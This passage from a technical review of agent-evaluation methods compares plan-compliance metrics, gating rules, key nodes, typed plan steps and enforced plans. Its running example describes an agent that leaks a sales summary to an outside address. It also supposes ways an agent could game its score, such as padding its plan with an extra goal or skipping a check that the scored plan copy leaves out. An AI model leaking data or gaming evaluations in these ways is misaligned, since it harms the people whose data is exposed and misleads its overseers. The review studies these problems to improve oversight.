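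Two trained annotators assigned actions to subgoals very consistently, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.987, and fewer than 2% of actions served more than one subgoal. The best language-model judge agreed with people in 94.1% of cases on whether the agent had completed a subgoal, close to the 95.6% agreement between people. It did much worse at judging whether an individual action made progress, scoring 74.7 against 94.1 for people on a scale where 100 is perfect. The judge's subgoal results are therefore more reliable than its action results.

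The ranking of models depends on the level:

| Model | Tasks with all feasible subgoals completed | Feasible subgoals completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 77.7% | 86.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 85.6% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 74.8% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 74.4% | 93.2% |

Claude Opus 4.8 completed the most tasks, but GPT-5.6-Luna completed the most subgoals. In the tasks they failed, Opus 4.8 left about 60% of the subgoals undone and Luna about 27%, assuming failed tasks had about as many subgoals as completed ones. A failure at one subgoal can block all the later ones, so one plausible reason for the gap is that Opus 4.8 tended to fail earlier.

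The judge was GPT-5.6-Sol, so it may have favored models from its own family. Wang and colleagues find it reassuring that the judge scored itself below four other models, but it did so only for whole tasks. For subgoals, GPT-5.6 models took the top three places, though this may simply reflect their performance.

Separate scores can also miss errors in the links between levels. *Alignment-Based Conformance Checking of Hierarchical Process Models* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024), a process-mining paper, compared an event log with a three-level model. Fitness was 0.94, 0.96 and 0.96 at the three levels but 0.88 overall, because the separate comparisons ignored how the levels fit together. The sales agent could make a similar mistake by checking the summary only after emailing it. An order test within each goal could still pass, because the agent writes the summary before checking it and begins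 preparing it before sending it.

### Harmful calls under a finished goal

A completed goal shows little about what the agent did along the way. In one *OSWorld-Pro* run, Claude Opus 5 completed every subgoal but also took 59 consecutive actions irrelevant to them. Those actions were only wasteful, but coverage also ignores harmful extra calls, so the email to the outsider doesn't lower the coverage score at any of the three levels.

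One remedy is to add prohibitions to the tree. *PentestJudge* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2025) graded an AI agent that tests the security of computer networks, using traces that averaged 138 tool calls. Its tree has one branch for the agent's objectives and others for how carefully and thoroughly the agent worked. A leaf can require, for example, that the agent leave a particular machine alone. The best judge had an F1 score of 0.83 against human experts. But the overall score is still a weighted average of the branches, so an agent that breaks such a rule can make up the lost points elsewhere.

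*Mind2Web 2* (2025), which grades the answers of web-research agents, prevents this with a "gate-then-average" rule. Some entries are critical, and failing one gives its parent entry a score of 0. If all the critical entries pass, the parent's score is the average of the other entries. *CAP* (2026), a test of browser agents, uses the same rule.

*PPT-Eval* (Gandhi, Suryanarayanan and colleagues, 2026) found this too harsh for slide editing, where an agent can make real progress and still get 0. Its alternative averages the critical entries and subtracts a penalty of up to 0.3 for failures among the rest. On a sample of tasks, the resulting scores ranked attempts much as people did (a Kendall's tau of 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement).

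The rules give very different results for the sales job. Suppose two entries are critical: the finance team gets the summary, and nobody outside the company gets it. The other two are that the figures come from the planned file and that the agent checks the summary. In all three runs below, the team gets the summary and the agent uses the planned file.

| Run | Plain average | Gate-then-average | *PPT-Eval* formula |
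|---|---|---|---|
| Leaks the summary, skips the check | 0.50 | 0 | 0.35 |
| Leaks the summary, makes the check | 0.75 | 0 | 0.50 |
| No leak, skips the check | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.85 |

The plain average gives the last two runs the same score. Gating suits a leak better than the gentler formula does, because nobody can take back a sent email. But if the manager considers the check binding and marks it critical too, all three runs score 0, so a leak and an omission get the same score.

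Critical entries also protect only against harm that somebody foresaw. The "minefields" in *DynamicMCPBench*, which are forbidden calls that cause a run to fail, have the same limit. Looking for calls that fit only at the top level doesn't require anyone to predict the mistake, so it is worth doing even when the tree contains prohibitions.

### Who writes the hierarchy

Detailed trees take a lot of work. *PaperBench* needed several weeks for each paper and found it hard to train others to write good requirements. *PPT-Eval* took about 150 hours for 120 tasks, even though language models wrote the first drafts. *Mind2Web 2* took at least 1,000 hours for 130 tasks and their grading programs, whose trees average 50 entries. As with the hand-checked automata in *CORE*, that is too much work for a plan that an agent will carry out once.

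A language model could add goals above a detailed plan or sub-steps below a vague one. *OSWorld-Pro* used a model to write its subgoals, which people then corrected. The model would have to add steps without seeing the trace, and even then the agent wouldn't have committed to them. If a model expanded Plan A into Plan C, the agent would lose points for skipping a check it had never promised to do.

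The agent could instead write all the levels itself, as some planners already do, but it would then also control the weights. Averaging upward limits how much the agent can gain by padding a goal with extra sub-steps, since "prepare the summary" can never contribute more than half of the score. The agent could avoid that limit by adding a new top-level goal. If it had added "tidy up the working folder" and done it, its combined score would have risen from 0.58 to 0.72.

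The agent would also control the wording that the warning sign depends on. If the middle level said only "email the summary", the message to the outsider would fit the plan at that level, along with the extra spreadsheet and the failed computation.

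## Requiring every plan at the same level of detail

An evaluator can set one level of detail for every plan instead of letting the agent choose. Plans A, B and C would then become a single plan for the sales job, and two agents that made the same calls would get the same score. Researchers have set the level using a short list of phases, a list of states that every successful run must reach, or a fixed vocabulary of steps.

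### A short list of phases

The standing plan that Liu and colleagues studied has four phases, which are navigate, reproduce, patch and validate. Labeling each action with the first letter of its phase turns a run into a string. One successful run of nine actions became N R R P V V V P V.

The method comes from *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (2025), which calls the set of letters an alphabet and points out that a different alphabet gives a different view of the same run. Liu and colleagues compare the string with the plan on three measures:

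- Phase compliance = planned phases that occur in the run ÷ all planned phases
- Order compliance = the largest number of planned phases whose first occurrences follow the planned order ÷ all planned phases
- Phase fidelity = number of planned phases ÷ number of different phases in the plan and the run taken together

The overall score is their geometric mean:

Plan compliance = (phase compliance × order compliance × phase fidelity)^(1/3)

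Phase compliance is coverage measured over phases instead of steps. Phase fidelity loosely resembles the explained share, but it counts kinds of action instead of individual calls. The overall score is the product of the three measures, so it is 0 if any of them is 0.

In one of the paper's example runs, the agent navigated for three steps, patched the program and submitted its work without reproducing the bug or validating the patch. The patch didn't fix the bug. Two of the plan's four phases occurred, so phase compliance is 0.5. Those two occurred in the right order, but order compliance is also calculated out of four, so it is 0.5 too. The agent did nothing outside the plan, so phase fidelity is 1. Plan compliance is the cube root of 0.5 × 0.5 × 1, or about 0.63.

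A skipped phase therefore counts twice. An agent that skips one of the four phases but does everything else correctly scores 0.83. In another example, the agent started reproducing the bug before looking at the code, so its order compliance was 3/4. If it did nothing outside the plan, it scores 0.91.

### Compliance and success in coding agents

Liu and colleagues analyzed 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a program that lets a language model read, edit and run code (one version of the abstract counts 16,991). Most of the runs were attempts at the 500 bug reports in SWE-bench Verified. The researchers used four models and eight plan settings:

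- the standard four-phase plan
- no plan
- the standard plan without reproduction
- the standard plan without validation
- the standard plan with the project's existing tests run near the start and at the end
- the standard plan with a summary of the changes at the end
- the standard plan with patching before reproduction
- the standard plan, repeated to the agent every five steps

The table gives results under the standard plan.

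| Model | Bugs fixed | Compliance when it fixed the bug | Compliance when it didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral-small | 64.8% | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| GPT-5 mini | 56.3% | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 39.4% | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38.4% | 0.83 | 0.81 |

Compliance was slightly higher in successful runs for three of the models, but the difference was statistically significant only for Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1. For GPT-5 mini, compliance was lower in successful runs, though not significantly. It often skipped the reproduction step on easy bugs, where the bug report tends to include the problem's location, and followed the plan more closely on hard ones. Compliance in its successful runs averaged 0.75 on easy bugs and 0.83 on hard ones. Skipping a step that an easy task doesn't need is sensible, but it lowers the compliance score.

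All four models fixed fewer bugs without a plan. The drop was small for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini, which mostly worked in the standard way without instructions, and larger for the DeepSeek models. Liu and colleagues conclude that an incomplete plan does more harm than no plan. Some of that harm came from an unusual failure, in which DeepSeek-R1 often stopped producing valid tool calls when the plan left out reproducing the bug. Adding the existing tests to the plan worsened DeepSeek-V3's results, probably because the tests' long output early in the run distracted it from the bug.

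Repeating the plan every five steps improved success for every model, but DeepSeek-R1's average compliance in failed runs fell from 0.72 under the standard plan to 0.42 with the reminders.

The plan also kept models from fixing some bugs. Without a plan, each model fixed between 11 and 34 bugs that it had missed with one, although only 4 to 16 of these remained after the researchers allowed for chance variation between runs. In the cases they inspected, the standard plan had led the model to write a faulty reproduction test, and the model then repeatedly failed to write a patch that passed it. The researchers recommend using compliance as a warning signal rather than trying to maximize it.

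All four models are much weaker than the strongest models of late 2026, and their training data may have included these bug reports. Compliance was 13% lower on average on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set that is probably less well represented in that data.

### Agreement on single actions and on whole runs

The phase labels for 320 single actions had a kappa of 0.99, compared with 0.35 for the judgments Oota and colleagues collected on whole household runs. Because the people had different tasks, this comparison doesn't show that fixing the level of detail caused the difference in agreement.

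Labeling one action means choosing from a few broad categories that are the same for every run. Judging a whole run against a free-form plan means interpreting each step, finding the calls that carried it out, deciding whether their order was acceptable, and giving a single verdict, which a disagreement at any point can change. Suppose two people agree on 99% of single actions and their disagreements are independent. They will agree on every action in a 50-action run only about 61% of the time. High agreement on actions therefore doesn't guarantee equally high agreement on runs, although some disagreements wouldn't affect a phase score, since one extra patching action doesn't change it.

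For a fair comparison, the same people would have to judge the same runs twice, once against the agents' own plans and once against a phase list.

### Required intermediate states

A fixed-level plan can also list the results an agent has to reach and leave the route open. *WebCanvas* (Pan, Kong and colleagues, 2024) calls these key nodes and defines them as steps that a web task requires whatever path the agent takes. One task is to find top-rated upcoming adventure movies on the review site Rotten Tomatoes. The agent may start from the site's home page or a search engine, and may choose the genre before or after sorting by popularity. On any route, it has to reach the page of upcoming movies, filter by genre and sort by popularity, so the task has three key nodes.

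Software checks most key nodes by the web address, which changes less often than a page's layout. Where the address isn't enough, the software checks which part of the page the agent used or what the agent entered there. A language model compares meanings when the exact text may vary. The share of key nodes reached is a form of coverage.

The resulting dataset, Mind2Web-Live, has 542 tasks with 2,439 key nodes. The annotators recorded 4,550 steps while doing the same tasks, so nearly half of those steps were probably optional. Retries, extra look-ups, equivalent tools and harmless changes of order don't lower an agent's coverage.

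For the sales summary, the key nodes might be that the regional totals exist, the summary exists and the finance team has it. The agent reaches all three whether or not it also sends the email to an outside address (c9). Pan and colleagues also report the number of steps per key node reached, which would be 9/3 with the leak and 8/3 without it. An extra file search would raise that figure by the same amount.

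Key nodes also take work to define and maintain. Of the 780 tasks the researchers started with, 96 no longer worked on the live websites. They dropped another 142, about a fifth of the rest, because the task was ambiguous or its key nodes were hard to define clearly. They had to repair 18 tasks within three months. When the models of the time tried to write key nodes without a human reference, they made mistakes that hurt their performance. Current models may well do better, but an evaluator can't assume that every task has an obvious set of essential states.

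Even a list of key nodes doesn't determine how many steps a plan should have. The dataset averages 4.5 key nodes per task, but when Aghzal and colleagues turned the nodes for its 104 test tasks into written plans, the plans averaged 3.04 steps.

### A set vocabulary of typed steps

A typed step names an operation from a fixed list and fills in the details that the operation requires. The sales plan could look like this:

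| Step | Operation | Required details |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find | File: October sales |
| 2 | Compute | Quantity: totals; grouping: region |
| 3 | Write | Document: summary |
| 4 | Send | Document: summary; recipient: finance team |

"Send it out" is an invalid step here because it leaves the recipient blank. If several calls can match one step, the agent gets the same scores as for Plan B, and the leak is again the only unmatched call. Requiring a field can control how specific each step is, which limiting the number of steps can't do.

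Some recent systems already plan in this way, mainly for safety. In *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* (2026), operations come from a catalog, and software checks each one's details against the required format, the current state of the task and the application's authorization rules. *Soteria* (2026) goes further by trying to prove, before a plan runs, that every tool call meets the tool's requirements, that the plan can't get stuck, and that every possible run obeys the stated policies. It also tracks which earlier results went into each value. With suitable policies, it could presumably reject a plan that sends sales figures outside the company, whereas a fidelity score could only reveal the leak afterward.

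A fixed vocabulary doesn't necessarily fix the level of detail, though. A plan in *Soteria* can call a smaller plan, and the check on the larger plan covers only the conditions that the smaller one requires and guarantees, not the steps inside it. An agent could therefore define "prepare the summary" and "send it out" as two smaller plans and reproduce Plan A in typed form. The evaluator has to specify which operations may appear at the level being scored and what details each must include.

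A step can also have the right form but the wrong content. In one task from Aghzal and colleagues, the human plan called for Audi cars made between 1992 and 2015. The matching step in the model's formal plan filtered by year with the value "before 2015", which is well formed but omits the 1992 limit.

Evaluators also need a rule for steps that don't fit the vocabulary. *LexiCon* (2025), a test of planning under constraints, asks models to write actions in a set format. If an action doesn't fit, the software replaces it with the valid action closest in spelling. This is a practical way to handle typos, but it can reverse an action's meaning. If an agent wrote "unlock door" and the only valid actions were "lock door" and "open door", the software would replace it with "lock door".

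### The distortion that remains

Broad phases hide much the same things as vague steps. Liu and colleagues count one patching phase whether the agent changed one line or rewrote forty unrelated files, and a single useless test can earn full credit for reproduction. If the phases for office work were find, compute, write and send, the sales agent would get a perfect score despite the leak, because all nine of its calls would fit. Call c7 would count as "find" and both emails as "send".

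The number of phases matters too. The next table shows the effect of a single departure on an otherwise perfect run.

| Phases in the plan | Phase fidelity with one out-of-plan kind of action | Plan compliance in that case | Plan compliance if the agent instead skips one phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3/4 | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 4/5 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 10/11 | 0.97 | 0.93 |

One kind of out-of-plan action lowers phase fidelity to 0.80 when the plan has four phases but only to 0.91 when it has ten. The score is the same whether the agent took one action of that kind or a hundred. Dividing the same work into more phases therefore makes both kinds of departure look smaller.

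Scores are comparable only when they are measured against the same list of phases, and the plans in the study by Liu and colleagues range from three phases to six. On SWE-bench Pro, most agents skipped reproducing the bug and had relatively high compliance with the plan that omitted this phase. An agent that never reproduces bugs scores better when the plan doesn't include that step.

Devstral-small's phase fidelity varied widely depending on which phases the plan included. It was about 0.80 under the standard plan, largely because the model also ran the project's existing tests, which that plan didn't include. When the plan included those tests as phases, phase fidelity was 1.00. When the plan left out reproduction, it fell to about 0.53, because the model usually reproduced the bug anyway. These were separate runs with different instructions, so some of the model's behavior may have changed.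 But it largely kept to its own way of working, so most of the difference in scores probably comes from which phases each plan included.

An evaluator can limit these effects by using the same list for all agents and tasks in a comparison and reporting unusual actions separately. The choice of list still determines what the score can detect.

### The cost to the agent

Requiring the same level of detail in every plan may also make agents perform worse. *From Coarse to Fine* argues that any single level is too detailed for simple tasks and not detailed enough for complex ones. Its planner, AdaPlan-H, writes a coarse plan first, then writes one or two more detailed versions if the task seems to need them.

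To create training examples, the researchers had GPT-4o write plans with three levels. A small agent then tried each task with only the first level, with the first two, and with all three. The researchers kept the version that earned the highest average reward, preferring fewer levels. They compared the trained planner with MPO, a similarly trained planner that writes every plan at a single level.

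The tests used five agents in ALFWorld, the simulated home, and ScienceWorld, a set of text-based science experiments. Each environment had one set of tasks similar to the training tasks and another of unfamiliar ones. AdaPlan-H did better in 18 of the 20 comparisons. On unfamiliar tasks, it gained 2.9 to 6.7 percentage points in ALFWorld, but in ScienceWorld the results ranged from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 3.2.

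Another test supports adaptive planning less clearly. In it, the researchers trained planners that each wrote a fixed number of levels (one, two or three). Scores are out of 100.

| Plan | ALFWorld, familiar | ALFWorld, unfamiliar | ScienceWorld, familiar | ScienceWorld, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always one level | 25.7 | 23.9 | 53.3 | 49.6 |
| Always two levels | 52.9 | 38.1 | 50.1 | 52.6 |
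| Always three levels | 50.0 | 50.8 | 62.6 | 56.0 |
| Adaptive | 54.3 | 59.0 | 58.8 | 55.3 |

In ScienceWorld, always writing plans at three levels of detail worked better than adapting. In ALFWorld, the coarse level alone did much worse, so an agent limited to a list of phases might also perform much worse. But the three-level plans combine coarse and detailed versions of the same plan, so their success isn't evidence for using only a detailed plan either.

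The planner and four of the five agents were models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the fifth agent was GPT-4o-mini. These models need far more guidance than the best agents of late 2026, which may lose little from a coarse plan and may also be better at ignoring unhelpful detail.

In *Does The Way You Plan Matter?* (Zambrano, Marjanović and colleagues, 2026), one model wrote a plan from the task and a screenshot of the starting page, and the same or another model carried it out. The researchers report in an appendix that detailed, low-level plans could limit exploration on easy web tasks. Agents sometimes failed because the plan made them search for exact words or sections when a more flexible search would have worked.

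This is plausible, but the evidence is limited. The study counted a task as easy only if five models each solved it in all five attempts without a separate planner, and only 14 tasks qualified. With plans, nearly every result was still 100%. The clearest exception was a model that failed every attempt at two of the tasks when its plan was written as a paragraph. The study didn't compare the same plan at different levels of detail.

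A required level of detail can also exclude something important, as the instructions for numbered plans in that study show. The planner must list high-level subtasks, without specifying mouse clicks and without including any step that confirms or validates another. Under the last rule, Plan C couldn't include its check of the summary, so nobody could hold the agent to that check.

### A free plan with a fixed-level copy

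To limit the burden of this requirement, the agent can plan however it likes and also write a second plan at the required level of detail, which the evaluator uses only for scoring. This should add little beyond the time it takes to write the second plan. But it leaves open how to ensure that the two plans match.

If nothing ties the fixed-level copy to the agent's own plan, the copy may have little to do with how the agent works. Suppose the agent's own plan says to send the summary to the finance team and an outside accountant, but the copy mentions only the finance team. The evaluator would still notice the email to the accountant, because the trace wouldn't match the copy. If instead the agent's own plan includes a check of the summary, and the required level of detail leaves out checks, the agent could skip the check and get a perfect score, even though a manager who had read the fuller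 plan would expect it.

The evaluator could translate the agent's plan instead of asking the agent for a copy, but the agent might then lose points for a bad translation. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reports a test in which models translated task descriptions into PDDL, a formal planning language. The output was usually valid PDDL, but it had the right meaning only 24.8% to 34.2% of the time. Newer models may be much more accurate, and a list of steps may be easier to translate than a whole planning problem. Still, software that checks only the form of a translated plan would miss most errors of this kind.

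Translating a plan can also add commitments to it. *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (2025) describes a method that turns a plan in ordinary language into a formal model whose actions happen in numbered stages. This makes the plan easy to check but also makes the order of the list binding. If the agent had listed two independent lookups in no particular order, the formal version would treat one order as correct.

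Generating one version from the other with fixed rules links them more reliably. In *ActionEngine* (2026), the planner writes a sketch of abstract operations for a website. A compiler then expands each operation into concrete actions, using a stored map of the site and no further model calls. The two levels agree as long as the map and the compiler are correct. This works for websites that somebody has already mapped, but would be much harder for open-ended office work.

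For the sales job, it would probably be enough to show the manager both versions before the run and ask them to approve the one that will be scored. An evaluator could also score the trace against both plans. If a call fits only one, either the plans disagree or one leaves out something the other includes, and a person can look at that call.

The strictest option is to force the agent to follow its plan. In *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning*, any action the agent proposes to execute must be the first action of the validated plan. Oota and colleagues tested programs that give the agent one step of the plan at a time, and they didn't score the order of steps in those runs because the program guarantees it.

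Having a program control the steps had mixed effects on success. In ALFWorld, DeepSeek solved 48% of tasks when a general-purpose loop received the plan only as advice. When a program handed out the steps, it solved between 56% and 84%, depending on the type of plan (excluding one type that allowed several attempts). On WebArena's website tasks, it solved 47% with the plan as advice but 37% when a program carried out a plan that the agent couldn't revise.

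Once software enforces the order of the steps, an order score no longer measures anything about the agent. Coverage remains informative, because an agent can receive every step in order and still fail to finish some of them, as DeepSeek often did with its hierarchical plans in ALFWorld.
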